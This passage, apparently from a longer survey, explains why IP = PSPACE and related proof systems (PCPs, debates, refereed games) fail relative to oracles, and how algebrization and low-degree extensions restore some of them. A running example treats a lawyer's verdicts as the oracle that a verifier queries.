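which has the same values at 0 and 1 but degree 1. Applied to y(1 − y), the operation gives 0. Each such replacement adds a round to the protocol. If the current claim is that the reduced polynomial has the value v at r, the prover sends q, and the verifier checks that (1 − r)q(0) + rq(1) = v and picks a new random point for q. Reducing every variable after every quantifier takes on the order of n² additional rounds, and the degrees never get large.

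With either method, the verifier can check any claim in TQBF. Every PSPACE problem reduces to TQBF, so PSPACE is contained in IP. The reverse containment was already known. A machine with polynomial memory can go through all possible conversations one at a time, reusing its memory, and compute the highest probability with which any prover can make the verifier accept. This machine only has to simulate the verifier, so the argument works for every oracle.

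The abstract of Shamir's *IP=PSPACE (interactive proof=polynomial space)* (1990) also states that the verifier needs only public coins. The verifier can reveal each random number as soon as the prover has committed to a polynomial, whereas in the protocol for telling two networks apart it had to hide which network it had picked.

### The same run with an oracle gate

We can replace x1 OR x2 with an oracle gate O(x1, x2) that has the same truth table, so O(0, 0) is 0 and the other three values are 1. The formula becomes O(x1, x2) AND NOT x3 and still has three satisfying assignments. The verifier can query O at any pair of bits but has no formula for it. According to Fortnow, deciding whether quantified formulas with O gates are true is complete for PSPACE^O, just as TQBF is for PSPACE, so a proof of IP^O = PSPACE^O along Shamir's lines would have to handle these gates.

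For the contract, x1 could record whether a clause contains a liability cap, x2 whether it contains a notice period, and x3 whether it exceeds the permitted length. A program can check the length. O is the lawyer's verdict on the wording, and the lawyer objects only if both the cap and the notice period are missing. The prover claims that exactly three of the eight possible drafts pass.

The checks during the rounds involve only the polynomials that the prover sends, so the run can go as before, with X + 1, then 5 − 4Y, then 78(1 − Z), and a final value of 5. For the last check, the verifier has to compute O(5, 7) × (1 − 10), but O has no value at (5, 7). The lawyer can read a draft with a liability cap or one without, but no draft corresponds to x1 = 5, since 5 is only a remainder modulo 101 and not a number of liability caps. The verifier therefore can't get the missing value by asking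 the lawyer.

The verifier could ask the prover for the missing value, but this removes almost all protection. The dishonest prover in the table ended with 94, which is 12 × (−9) modulo 101. If it claims that O(5, 7) is 12, the last check succeeds and the verifier accepts the false claim of 4. This works for almost any challenges, because the prover can send a third polynomial of the form c(1 − Z) and later claim that the missing value is c. The verifier can be sure of catching the lie only if r1 and r2 are each 0 or 1, so that it can query O at that point, which happens with probability 4/10,201.

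The verifier also cannot refute the value 12 by querying O at the four pairs of bits. O has many low-degree extensions, which are polynomials of small degree that agree with it on zeros and ones. One is x1 + x2 − x1x2, with the value 78 at (5, 7). Adding x1(1 − x1) gives another. The added term is 0 when x1 is 0 or 1, so no Boolean answer changes. At x1 = 5 it is −20, so the value at (5, 7) becomes 58. An honest prover who uses the second extension sends 1 + 3X − 2X², then 86 − 4Y, then 58(1 − Z), and ends with 84 instead of 5. These polynomials also pass all the checks during the rounds, if the verifier allows degree 2 in the first one. Adding 74x1(1 − x1) to the first extension instead gives the value 12 that the dishonest prover needs. Suitable multiples of x1(1 − x1) can produce any of the 101 field elements as the value at (5, 7), so O's four answers on pairs of bits do not rule out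 any of them.

Shamir and Shen relied on this same freedom. They could lower a polynomial's degree by changing its values at inputs other than zeros and ones, since those values had no meaning of their own. In their proofs, however, the verifier has the formula, so the prover and verifier both know which polynomial they are using.

### The cost of fixing the extension

The prover and the verifier could agree in advance on one particular extension. The natural choice is the multilinear one, which has degree at most 1 in each variable. Every Boolean function has exactly one multilinear extension. For two bits, it is

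O(0, 0)(1 − x1)(1 − x2) + O(0, 1)(1 − x1)x2 + O(1, 0)x1(1 − x2) + O(1, 1)x1x2.

At (5, 7), the four answers have weights 24, −28, −30 and 35. With the answers 0, 1, 1 and 1, the value is −28 − 30 + 35 = −23, which is 78 in the field, as in the original run. None of the weights is zero in the field, so changing any one answer changes the value. The verifier can therefore complete the last check, but only by querying O at all four pairs of bits.

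A gate with l input bits has 2^l answers, one for each input, and all of them have nonzero weight at a point where no coordinate is 0 or 1. A coordinate of 0 or 1 makes some weights zero, but a random point over a large field almost never has one. Computing the multilinear extension from Boolean answers therefore takes up to 2^l queries. For the clause with twenty optional phrases, that is 1,048,576 verdicts, as many as it takes to check every wording without a prover. A question of 125 eight-bit characters has 1,000 bits, and making 2^1000 queries is infeasible.

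Handing this computation to the prover is circular. The value at (5, 7) is a sum over inputs of zeros and ones, and each term is an oracle answer times a known weight, so the verifier could run sumcheck on it. But to finish, the verifier would need the value of O's extension at a new random point.

Sampling does not help either, because it gives only an estimate and the protocol needs the exact field element. At (1/2, 1/2) all four weights are 1/4, so the value is the average of the four verdicts, 3/4. With many more inputs, a verifier could estimate such an average from a few hundred random verdicts, but in a finite field a close estimate is no better than any other wrong value. In the field of 101 elements, 3/4 is 26, whereas an estimate of 2/3 would be 68. At most points the weights are not even probabilities. Two of the weights at (5, 7), for example, are −28 and −30.

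An ordinary program avoids these difficulties at any input length because it breaks down into gates with one or two inputs, such as AND and OR, whose truth tables have at most four rows. The verifier has all of these tables, so it can write down a polynomial for every gate. An oracle gate with l input bits can't be broken down, and the verifier can read only the rows it queries out of the 2^l in the gate's truth table.

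Complexity theorists disagreed about which property of ordinary computation makes IP = PSPACE true when it fails relative to some oracles. Sanjeev Arora, Russell Impagliazzo and Umesh Vazirani suggested local checkability, which means that the record of a computation can be verified by many small checks, each looking at only a few symbols. A check this small has no room to write out a long oracle query, so they concluded that local checkability does not relativize. Fortnow objected that this conclusion depends on how they gave the checker access to the oracle. If the checker can instead point to where the query appears in the record and have the oracle read it there, local checking works for every oracle. Fortnow attributed the difference to algebra instead, and supported this by showing that IP = PSPACE holds relative to certain oracles that also supply the values of their own multilinear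 extensions.

Lund and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their own protocol. The permanent is a fixed function that doesn't depend on the oracle, so counting problems that involve a sufficiently complicated oracle don't reduce to permanents. Babai thought that the new techniques cast serious doubt on the predictive value of oracle separations, but Fortnow and Sipser's result still held as a theorem about computations that contain a black box.

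## 1990 to 1997: IP = PSPACE fails relative to a random oracle

A theorem may still be true relative to an oracle even when a proof of it fails at an oracle call. For example, IP and PSPACE are equal relative to a TQBF oracle because the verifier doesn't need a prover, an argument that uses no polynomials. Showing that the theorem is false relative to some oracle requires a counterexample.

Fortnow and Sipser's oracle is such a counterexample, since PSPACE^O contains coNP^O. But they chose its strings to make particular verifiers fail, and human judges aren't designed for that purpose. In 1990, Benny Chor, Oded Goldreich and Johan Håstad, and separately a group around Juris Hartmanis at Cornell, found that an oracle chosen by coin tosses is also a counterexample. In their joint paper, Chang and colleagues prove that IP^O differs from PSPACE^O for almost every oracle O.

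### Odd and even oracles

The test problem is whether O contains an odd number of strings of length n. A machine with polynomial memory can check all 2^n strings and flip a single bit each time it finds one in O, so the problem is in PSPACE^O. The proof that the problem has no interactive proof adapts the earlier argument about one changed answer.

1. Let V be a verifier that makes at most q queries on inputs of length n. For each oracle, let the prover be the one that does best against V. As before, the probabilities that V queries the various strings of length n add up to at most q.
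2. Average these probabilities over all oracles. Some string x has an average of at most q/2^n, so V queries x with probability above 1/3 for at most a fraction 3q/2^n of the oracles.
3. Pair each oracle with the one that differs from it only in x. In every pair, one oracle is odd and the other is even.
4. Suppose V works for the odd oracle, so the best prover convinces it with probability above 2/3. If V rarely queries x, the same strategy makes it accept the false claim about the even oracle with probability above 1/3.

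V therefore fails for at least one oracle in at least a fraction 1 − 6q/2^n of the pairs. For n = 20 and 1,000 queries, V fails for at least 49.7 percent of all oracles. A verifier that ignores the prover and always answers "odd" fails for 50 percent of them.

For large n, V has at most a 2/3 chance of being right about a random oracle at length n. If we choose lengths so far apart that V cannot query strings of one length while working on a shorter one, the chance that V is right at the first i lengths is at most (2/3)^i, which goes to zero as i grows. Each verifier is a program, so there are only countably many verifiers, and the chance that at least one of them works is also zero.

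The second result of Chang and colleagues concerns a more natural claim than whether an oracle contains an odd number of strings. It shows that for almost every oracle O, some problem in coNP^O has no interactive proof. They pick out 2^(n/2) separate blocks of n/2 consecutive strings, and the claim is that no block lies entirely in O. For n = 40, there are 1,048,576 blocks of twenty strings. A given block lies entirely in a random oracle with probability 1/1,048,576, so the claim is true for about 37 percent of oracles, and exactly one block lies entirely in the oracle for about another 37 percent.

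If the claim is true, adding the missing strings of one block makes it false. For a verifier with 1,000 queries, at most 3,000 blocks can each have a 1/3 or greater chance of being examined. If any other block is filled, the prover's old strategy still convinces the verifier too often. The resulting oracles are about as common as those for which the claim was true, and the verifier fails for more than a third of all oracles.

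The contract version could be a clause with twenty optional phrases and a list of twenty possible disputes. The model claims that no wording of the clause would lose all twenty disputes. One wording that loses them all would refute the claim, and the lawyer could confirm this with twenty verdicts, but a model trying to get the claim accepted will not reveal that wording.

### The end of the random oracle hypothesis

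IP ≠ PSPACE holds for almost every oracle and is false without one, so Bennett and Gill's hypothesis is wrong.

Kurtz's earlier counterexample was less persuasive because only some of its machines had full access to the oracle. A polynomial-time machine with an oracle for satisfiability can decide every problem in NP. Adding a random oracle R seems to break this containment, but only because the formulas sent to the satisfiability oracle cannot include queries to R. Fortnow points out that if the formulas may include such queries, the containment holds for every oracle. In the comparison of IP and PSPACE, every machine has full access to O.

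The result shows that IP = PSPACE can fail relative to an oracle that nobody designed to break it. It does not prove that the equality fails for human judgment, because "almost every oracle" allows exceptions, and these could include all realistic judges.

### The soundness gap

A small change to the definition of interactive proofs makes the theorem true for every oracle. Chang and colleagues define the class IPP, which replaces the thresholds of 2/3 and 1/3 with a single threshold of 1/2. The verifier must accept true claims with probability above 1/2 and false ones with probability below 1/2, however small the difference. They prove that IPP^O = PSPACE^O for every oracle O.

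The protocol checks a computation that uses polynomial memory and takes 2^m steps. A configuration is a complete snapshot of the machine at one moment.

1. The prover claims that the computation leads from the initial configuration to an accepting one in 2^m steps.
2. The verifier asks for the configuration halfway through.
3. The verifier tosses a coin to choose the first or second half, and the claim about that half becomes the new claim.
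4. After m halvings, a single step remains. The verifier checks it directly, with an oracle query if the step contains one.

If the claim is true, an honest prover always passes. If it is false, at least one of the two halves is false, and the coin picks a false half with probability at least 1/2. The verifier therefore catches a false claim with probability at least 2^−m. It first rejects outright with probability slightly below 1/2, so that its overall acceptance probability is above 1/2 for a true claim with an honest prover and below 1/2 for a false one.

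With m = 20, the computation has about a million steps. The verifier accepts a true claim with probability about 0.50000024 and a false one with probability at most 0.49999976. If it skips the outright rejection and repeats the check 1,048,576 times, it catches a false claim with probability at least 63 percent, but that is as many checks as the computation has steps. For polynomial m, the verifier needs exponentially many repetitions, so the protocol is impractical.

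It does, however, show what arithmetization contributes. Each halving splits one claim into two, which the verifier must reduce to one again. If it picks one by coin toss, it drops the false claim up to half the time. The protocol for the permanent also merges two claims into one, but there a false claim almost always leads to another false claim, because a wrong polynomial is wrong at nearly every point. Without polynomials, the verifier can still check the computation step by step, but it loses the gap between true and false claims. A second prover with the opposite goal could replace the coin toss by pointing to the false half, and some debates work this way for every oracle.

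IPP also weakens the case for the random oracle hypothesis. IP, IPP and PSPACE are all equal without an oracle. For almost every oracle O, IPP^O still equals PSPACE^O but IP^O does not, so the hypothesis holds for IPP and fails for IP, even though the two classes have very similar definitions. Chang and colleagues left open whether random oracles are a reliable guide for some recognizable kinds of problems.

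### Proofs that a verifier samples

In 1992, Sanjeev Arora, Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy proved the PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem. For every problem in NP, it gives a format for written proofs that a verifier can check by tossing O(log n) coins and reading a constant number of bits. If the claim is true, some proof always passes, and if it is false, the verifier rejects every proof with probability at least 1/2.

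Fortnow shows that this theorem is false relative to some oracles, even if the verifier may toss polynomially many coins and read n^k bits of the proof, for any fixed k. The verifier must check that the oracle contains a string of length n^(2k). Normally the string itself could serve as the proof, but the verifier can read only n^k bits of it, too few to learn which string to query.

For a fixed sequence of coin tosses, the bits the verifier reads can take at most 2^(n^k) values. Each value leads to polynomially many oracle queries, so all possible proofs together can lead the verifier to query only a tiny fraction of the 2^(n^(2k)) strings. Averaging over the coin tosses then gives a string x for which the chance that any proof could lead the verifier to query x is below 1/4. Adding x to an oracle that contains no string of this length makes the claim true. But if some proof then convinced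 the verifier with certainty, the same proof would have convinced it with probability above 3/4 before x was added, when the claim was false.

Suppose a clause has forty optional phrases, and a verifier must check a model's claim that the lawyer would strike down one of the wordings. Forty bits specify the wording, and one verdict on it settles the matter. But if the verifier reads only ten bits of the model's proof, those bits have only 1,024 possible values. Even if each value leads to 100 queries, the queries cover at most 102,400 of the more than a trillion wordings. The verifier fails because it reads too little of the proof to find out which wording to ask about.

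### Two provers in separate rooms

MIP is the class of problems with interactive proofs in which the verifier questions several provers who cannot communicate. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that MIP = NEXP. Separating the provers helps because none can adapt its answers to what another was asked, so together they behave like a written proof that cannot change during the check. Fortnow, John Rompel and Michael Sipser had already shown that MIP contains exactly the problems with proofs of up to exponential length that a verifier can check by reading polynomially many bits.

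According to Chang and colleagues, this equality also fails for almost every oracle, because the argument for one prover extends to several.

Fortnow has doubts about the usual way of giving MIP an oracle, because an exponentially long proof could describe exponentially long oracle strings, which a polynomial-time verifier has no time to query. Even if the verifier could query such strings, the theorem would still fail, because there would be an oracle relative to which MIP does not contain coNP.

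### Local checkability

Arora, Impagliazzo and Vazirani attributed such failures to local checkability, while Fortnow attributed them to algebra and objected to their rule for oracle access. The 1992 manuscript by Arora, Impagliazzo and Vazirani defines a proof checker that splits into many branches, each with random access to the input and to a written proof. The checker accepts only if every branch accepts. NP is exactly the class of problems this checker can verify with branches of O(log n) steps.

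In the contract example, the record might list each clause with the lawyer's verdict, and one branch could check the verdict on clause 700. If the record is a million characters long, log n is about 20, so a branch has time to write only a few dozen characters. It therefore can't copy out a 500-character clause for the lawyer.

Fortnow calls an access rule extremely weak if it keeps a machine from querying its own input. With his pointers, a branch only marks where the clause begins and ends. He proves that local checking with these pointers works for every oracle. The written proof being checked contains a satisfying assignment for a formula with oracle gates, together with the string that goes into each gate. A branch can point to one of these strings and compare the oracle's answer with the recorded answer.

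The dispute led to a public debate, which Fortnow recalls in *The Great Oracle Debate of 1993* (2009). He got hold of the manuscript, thought it completely missed the mark, and quickly wrote a response. The program committee of a complexity conference in San Diego did not accept the manuscript but arranged a debate between Fortnow and Impagliazzo. The two spent several hours beforehand discussing their models and found some common ground, so the debate was rather tame. In 2009 the manuscript was still unpublished, and Impagliazzo was still arguing that restricting the kinds of oracle access leads to worlds closer to our own. Fortnow replied that most known oracle constructions no longer work under such restrictions. He also noted that no technique, local or algebraic, had overcome any oracle result published since 1993 under the usual rules.

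Pointers seem the better model for a human judge, who can ask a lawyer about a clause without retyping it. The halving protocol for IPP also supports Fortnow's view, because its last check covers a single step and works for every oracle. But how the verifier accesses the oracle also affects his counterexample to the PCP theorem. If the verifier could query the oracle by pointing to a string in the proof, it could confirm that the oracle contains the string without reading it. This would remove the counterexample, though it would not prove the theorem for every oracle. Fortnow thought the usual access rule was fine for PCPs because the verifier runs in polynomial time, but he added that he might turn out to be wrong.

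### Debates with a busy voter

The provers in MIP cooperate, so one possible remedy is to make them opponents. *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) describes a voter who has time to catch only a few bits of a debate between two candidates. Player 1 claims that x is in L, player 0 claims that it is not, and they take turns writing on a shared tape. The verifier tosses O(log n) coins and reads a constant number of bits. If x is in L, player 1 has a strategy that always wins. If x is not in L, player 0 has a strategy that limits player 1's chance of winning to 1/2. Condon and colleagues prove that such debates decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

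The proof has two stages, and in the first the verifier reads a few whole rounds. The players debate a quantified formula, with player 1 choosing values for the "there exists" variables and player 0 for the "for all" variables. In each round, a player writes down a tree that contains the lines of play so far and its own reply to each of them. If the two players' final trees are valid, they have exactly one line of play in common. If this line is complete, the verifier evaluates the formula on it. If not, one player has been stalling, and the verifier compares a random earlier pair of rounds with the final ones to find out which one. For n variables and g rounds, the probability that a false formula passes is at most 2(n − 1)/(g − 3). With 100 variables and 2,003 rounds, this is just under 10 percent.

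This first stage also works if the formula contains oracle gates. The verifier evaluates the formula only on one complete assignment of true and false, and it can query the oracle for each gate.

The second stage uses the PCP theorem to reduce what the verifier reads from a few rounds to a few bits. The players write their moves in an error-correcting code, so that two different moves differ in many places. At the end, player 1 adds a probabilistically checkable proof for each sequence of the old verifier's coin tosses. Each proof shows that the old verifier would have accepted the debate, or that player 0 encoded a move badly. The new verifier picks one sequence and samples its proof. If the old verifier queries an oracle, the statement to prove contains oracle answers, and the PCP theorem no longer applies to it.

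Later constructions have the same limitation. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* makes the debates much shorter, with a total length close to the size of the original verifier's circuit. But the last step still applies a kind of PCP to that circuit, and an oracle has no circuit that a player could write down.

### How many bits the verifier has to read

The failure extends beyond this proof. Russell and Sundaram (1993), in *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE*, compare debates by how many bits the verifier reads. If the verifier may read any polynomial number of bits, then for every oracle O, debates decide exactly the problems in PSPACE^O, even without coin tosses. If it may read only O(n^k) bits for some fixed k, then for almost every oracle O, some problem in NP^O has no such debate, however many coins the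 verifier tosses.

The test problem is a random version of the one Fortnow used for PCPs. A string x is, in effect, special if |x| longer strings made from x are all in the oracle. A random oracle has on average one special string of each length, and the problem is to decide whether there is one of length n^(2k). A nondeterministic machine can guess the string and confirm it with n^(2k) queries. The verifier in a debate reads too few bits to learn which string to check, even if Player 1 knows the special string and wants to name it. The players' interests don't matter, because the counting covers everything either of them could write on the tape.

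This makes the constant-bit debates of Condon and colleagues strictly weaker than ordinary interactive proofs relative to a random oracle. The verifier in an interactive proof reads every message, so a single prover can state the special string in full. A single prover can also replace any of these debates. The debate verifier tosses O(log n) coins and reads a constant number of bits, so it has only polynomially many possible runs, and an IP verifier can go through all of them and make the oracle queries itself. Deciding whether player 1 has a winning strategy then no longer involves the oracle and is in PSPACE, so Shamir's protocol can settle it.

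But if the debate verifier may read n^k bits and toss polynomially many coins, neither class contains the other. If player 1 falsely claims that the oracle contains no string of a certain kind, player 0 can refute the claim by naming such a string, as long as it is short enough for the verifier to read. A single prover who wants the verifier to accept the claim would not reveal the string.

Russell and Sundaram also consider debates in which player 0 makes random moves, so player 1 is in effect a single prover answering random questions. Without an oracle, all six combinations in the table equal PSPACE.

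| Bits the verifier reads | Two opposed players, random oracle | One player and random moves, random oracle |
|---|---|---|
| A constant number, with O(log n) coin tosses | Strictly weaker than IP | Strictly weaker than IP |
| On the order of n^k for a fixed k, with polynomially many coin tosses | Neither contains nor lies within IP | Strictly weaker than IP |
| Any polynomial number | Equal to PSPACE, for every oracle | Equal to IP, for every oracle |

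For the lawyer's verdicts, this means a debate can keep its full power if the verifier reads enough of it. An opposing prover can help by pointing out a bad wording, but the verifier must be able to read that wording or at least pass it to the lawyer.

Because the verifier has few possible runs, oracle results about it are also connected to major open questions in complexity theory. If P equalled PSPACE, a polynomial-time machine could list all the runs of a debate verifier that tosses O(log n) coins and reads O(log n) bits, fill in the oracle's answers, and decide who wins. But relative to every oracle, exponential time contains more problems than polynomial time. Russell and Sundaram conclude that finding an oracle relative to which these debates decide everything in exponential time would prove P ≠ PSPACE. Fortnow had proved the corresponding statement for PCPs and P ≠ NP.

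### Asking each side one question

Another way to save work is to reduce the number of rounds. In a refereed game, a verifier exchanges messages with two opposed provers, neither of whom sees the other's messages. Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian showed in 1997 that games with polynomially many turns can decide every problem in EXP, the class of problems decidable in exponential time. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* explains that their proof is based on the arithmetization technique behind IP = PSPACE. Feige and Kilian also showed that games in which the verifier asks each prover a single question, at the same time, decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

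If two parties amend a contract a hundred times, a public debate about it would follow the negotiation move by move. If the rules for a good contract were an ordinary formula, Feige and Kilian's second result would reduce the debate to one question for each side. But when the oracle is a lawyer who judges the contract, the verifier again has no polynomial for the lawyer's verdicts.

*Class Description*, a copy of an online catalogue of complexity classes, lists the one-question games and PSPACE as "equal, unrelativized", so the equality may not hold for computations that use an oracle. This is weaker evidence than the results on IP and on debates with few bits, where the theorems are false relative to a random oracle.

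## 2008 to 2025: Algebrization and what a low-degree oracle would supply

Some proofs that use polynomials still work when the computation can call an oracle. Aaronson and Wigderson note that Feige and Kilian's theorem about games with polynomially many turns holds for every oracle, though they leave out the details. The theorem's proof turns only the record of the computation into a polynomial. That record is a string of bits that already includes the oracle's answers, and every string of bits has a multilinear extension. The proof of IP = PSPACE needs more, because its verifier has to evaluate a polynomial for the oracle itself.

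In 2008, Aaronson and Wigderson studied what happens if the oracle supplies that polynomial. They wanted to know whether the techniques behind IP = PSPACE could settle P versus NP, but their definition also describes what a human judge would have to do for algebraic proofs to work.

### Different oracles for the two sides

An extension Õ of an oracle O consists of one polynomial for each input length m and each finite field. The polynomial has m variables and agrees with O on all strings of m bits. Its degree in each variable is at most a constant, which is the same for all lengths and fields. Aaronson and Wigderson never need a degree above 2. A machine with access to Õ may query it at any point with coordinates in the field.

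- An inclusion of C in D algebrizes if, for every oracle O and every extension Õ, C^O lies in D^Õ.
- A separation, which states that C does not lie in D, algebrizes if, for every O and Õ, C^Õ does not lie in D^O.

Only one of the two classes gets the extension, and Aaronson and Wigderson give three reasons for this. One is that every relativizing theorem then algebrizes as well. If C^O lies in D^O, it also lies in D^Õ, because a machine can query Õ at strings of bits and get O's answers.

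The definition also fits the limits of the known proofs. If the computation to be checked could query Õ too, it might use the answers without regard to the polynomial structure, for example by testing one binary digit of a field element. Aaronson and Wigderson did not know how to prove IP^Õ = PSPACE^Õ for every extension.

The asymmetry does not affect their conclusion about P and NP. If O is a PSPACE-complete problem, a machine with polynomial memory can compute its multilinear extension, so even NP^Õ lies in P^O. They also construct an oracle for which NP^O does not lie in P^Õ. Algebrizing techniques therefore cannot settle P versus NP, even if both classes have access to the extension.

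The asymmetry is natural in the contract example because the claim concerns the lawyer's verdicts on actual wordings, and only the verifier needs values at other points.

### The last step of sumcheck

To prove that IP = PSPACE algebrizes, Aaronson and Wigderson start with counting the inputs that a circuit with oracle gates accepts. They give each gate a variable that records its output, and write down a term that is 1 if the record is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an oracle gate with inputs x1 to xl and recorded output y, the term is

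y × Õ(x1, ..., xl) + (1 − y)(1 − Õ(x1, ..., xl)).

The product of all these terms and the variable for the final output is a low-degree polynomial. Its sum over all 0/1 assignments to its variables is the number of accepted inputs.

Sumcheck then runs as before until the last step, when the verifier has to evaluate the product at a random point and queries Õ for the missing oracle values. The verifier in Shamir's protocol also needs the oracle's polynomial only at the end, so PSPACE^O lies in IP^Õ for every oracle and every extension.

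In the run over the field of 101 elements, the verifier lacked the value of O at (5, 7). If Õ is the multilinear extension, a query there returns 78, so the honest prover passes the last check and the dishonest one fails it. Any other low-degree extension works too, as long as the honest prover uses the same one.

This raises the degree somewhat. For a formula of length L and an extension of degree d in each variable, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most L³d/p. With L = 1,000, d = 2 and a prime p above 2^100, this bound is below 10^−20.

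The theorem MIP = NEXP algebrizes similarly if oracle queries are short. In that protocol, the provers supply a polynomial for the exponentially long certificate, and the verifier tests at random points whether their answers have low degree. The provers could not supply Õ this way, because Õ has to agree with the lawyer, while the certificate only has to satisfy the verifier's checks. A low-degree polynomial that is wrong about a single wording would also pass the test, and the verifier would notice the error only by asking about that wording.

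### One query instead of a million

An extension can also make the prover unnecessary. At the point (1/2, ..., 1/2), all 2^n weights in the multilinear extension are equal, so

Õ(1/2, ..., 1/2) = (number of strings of length n in O) / 2^n.

Aaronson and Wigderson credit this observation to Ali Juma, Valentine Kabanets, Charles Rackoff and Amir Shpilka. It requires a field whose characteristic (the number of ones that add up to 0) is odd, because a field of characteristic 2 has no element 1/2. As in sumcheck, p must also be larger than 2^n so that the count cannot wrap around.

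Suppose a lawyer objects to 3 of the 1,048,576 wordings of a clause with twenty optional phrases. Over a large enough field, a single query to the multilinear extension returns 3/2^20, which multiplied by 2^20 gives the exact count. No polynomial number of ordinary verdicts can reveal that count, because any wording the verifier has not asked about could change it. One query to the extension also settles whether an oracle contains any string of length n, and one settles whether it contains an odd number of them, the two problems that no interactive proof could solve with ordinary queries.

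This shortcut depends on Õ having degree 1 in each variable. Aaronson and Wigderson prove that if the degree may be 2, a deterministic algorithm needs 2^n queries to find out whether O contains any string of length n.

1. Suppose the algorithm makes t queries, with t below 2^n, and every answer is 0.
2. A multilinear polynomial has 2^n free coefficients, and each query imposes one linear equation on them. Some multilinear polynomial is therefore 0 at all t points and 1 on at least 2^n − t strings of bits.
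3. Pick one of those strings, w, and multiply the polynomial by the multilinear polynomial that is 1 at w and 0 at every other string of bits.
4. The product has degree at most 2 in each variable. It is 0 at every queried point, but it extends an oracle that contains w. The zero polynomial gives the same answers and extends an empty oracle, so the algorithm cannot tell the two apart.

Tossing coins saves at most a constant factor.

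With a prover, however, any low-degree extension is enough. The claim that the lawyer objects to none of the wordings means that the sum of Õ over all of them is 0. Sumcheck reduces checking this sum to one query to Õ after twenty rounds. With degree 2 and a prime just above 1,048,576, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability below 0.004 percent. Without Õ, the verifier needed at least 349,526 verdicts.

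### What the lawyer would have to answer

Algebraic proofs therefore need a judge that can exactly evaluate one fixed low-degree polynomial at random points of a large field. The polynomial must agree with the judge's verdict on every actual text, and the prover must use the same polynomial.

Even if the lawyer knew the formula for the multilinear extension, computing its value at a random point would almost always take all 1,048,576 verdicts. At five minutes each, a single query would take about ten years of work without a break. One wrong verdict would make the answer wrong at almost every point. Extensions of degree 2 leave more freedom, but their values must still fit a single polynomial that gives the correct verdict on every wording.

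Unlike the lawyer, a model trained to imitate the lawyer is a program with known gates, so the verifier can turn it into a polynomial. But the proof is then about the model's verdicts. If the lawyer would reject a wording that the model accepts, the proof doesn't show the disagreement. Later work that keeps the algebra, such as succinct arguments for low-degree random oracles and a single-prover protocol of 2026, assumes that the oracle has low degree.

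### Splitting the oracle between two people

Some theorems about proofs would still not hold even if the judge could answer such queries. Aaronson and Wigderson show this using communication complexity, the study of how many bits two people must exchange to compute something that depends on what each of them knows.

Suppose Alice has the oracle's answers on strings that begin with 0, and Bob has its answers on strings that begin with 1. The multilinear extension is a weighted sum of answers, so each of them can compute the part of any value that comes from their own answers. In the example at (5, 7), Alice's answers contribute −28 and Bob's contribute −30 + 35 = 5, for a total of −23, or 78 in the field. To simulate a query, one of them sends the point and a partial sum to the other. An algorithm that makes T queries to Õ over a field F can therefore be simulated by a conversation of about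 T × n × log|F| bits, so a lower bound on the length of the conversation gives a lower bound on the number of queries.

The standard hard problem is Disjointness, in which Alice and Bob each hold N bits and want to know whether both have a 1 in the same position. Even if they may toss coins, they have to exchange a number of bits proportional to N. In the contract example, the matching question is whether two lawyers both object to any one wording. The query at (1/2, ..., 1/2) gives the total number of objections but doesn't show whether two of them concern the same wording. By the transfer, a verifier without a prover needs at least on the order of 2^n/(n log|F|) queries, where n includes the bit that selects the lawyer.

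The same simulation works for algorithms that read a written proof. MA is the class of problems for which a prover sends one message and a randomized verifier checks it. Hartmut Klauck had shown that such proofs need on the order of √N bits of communication to establish that two N-bit strings have no position where both contain a one. It follows that, for some oracle O, coNP^O does not lie in MA^Õ, even though the verifier can query Õ, the multilinear extension of O. So access to a low-degree judge would not be enough to replace all the rounds of sumcheck with one short written proof. Aaronson and Wigderson left open whether an algebrizing proof could use only a fixed number of rounds.

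They also report that Drucker used the transfer to find an oracle and extension for which the PCP theorem fails when the verifier reads a constant number of bits. Access to Õ would therefore restore IP = PSPACE but not the PCP theorem.

In general, if the communication version of a class C does not lie in the communication version of D, arithmetization alone cannot prove that C lies in D. NISZK contains problems with one-message proofs that reveal almost nothing beyond the truth of the claim. PP contains problems that a randomized machine can answer correctly with probability above 1/2, however small the margin. *On the Power of Statistical Zero Knowledge* (Bouland, Chen and colleagues, 2016) shows that the communication version of NISZK does not lie in that of PP, so no algebrizing proof can place NISZK inside PP.

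### One oracle for everyone

Giving the two sides different oracles leaves a logical gap. Let P/poly be the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can decide, with a separate circuit for each input length. Aaronson and Wigderson show that no algebrizing proof can establish that NEXP lies outside P/poly. But there might be one algebrizing proof that some class C lies in NEXP and another that C does not lie in P/poly, which together would imply that NEXP lies outside P/poly. The definition doesn't exclude this, because C has the oracle O in the first statement and Õ in the second.

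In *An Axiomatic Approach to Algebrization* (2009), Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Kolokolova close this gap by starting from an axiom, Arithmetic Checkability. It states that every NP problem has an efficiently computable family of low-degree polynomials f such that x is a yes instance exactly when f(x, y) is nonzero for some binary certificate y. This is a theorem for ordinary computation. When the NP machine and the program for f can both query an oracle, the axiom holds for some oracles but not others. Anything that follows from several consequences of the axiom is also a consequence, so combining permitted proofs cannot overcome the barrier.

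They prove that IP^O = PSPACE^O for every oracle that satisfies the axiom, including Fortnow's oracles that supply their own extensions. For any oracle L, such as a lawyer, one can construct an oracle A of this kind that answers every question about L and much more. Computing A with access to L takes polynomial memory, but it may take exponential time and exponentially many verdicts from L. The theorem therefore holds for an enhanced version of the lawyer that no actual lawyer could imitate.

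Aaronson and Wigderson had considered it extremely difficult to separate classes relative to Fortnow's oracles, which stack extensions on top of extensions. Impagliazzo and colleagues avoid the difficulty by giving Alice and Bob two different oracles and enhancing each one separately. The combined oracle still satisfies the axiom, and each query concerns only one half, so the person who holds that half can answer it. They thus show that the axiom cannot settle P versus NP and many other open questions. It also cannot prove the known theorem that NEXP lies in MIP, unless oracle queries are required to be short.

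Aydınlıoğlu and Bach (2017), in *Affine Relativization*, object that this approach does not recover the barrier for NEXP and P/poly. They instead use affine oracles, each of which supplies the multilinear extension of an arbitrary language over the fields with 2^k elements, for every k. A statement relativizes affinely if it holds whenever all parties have the same affine oracle. This definition applies to statements of any form, whereas algebrization covers only inclusions and separations.

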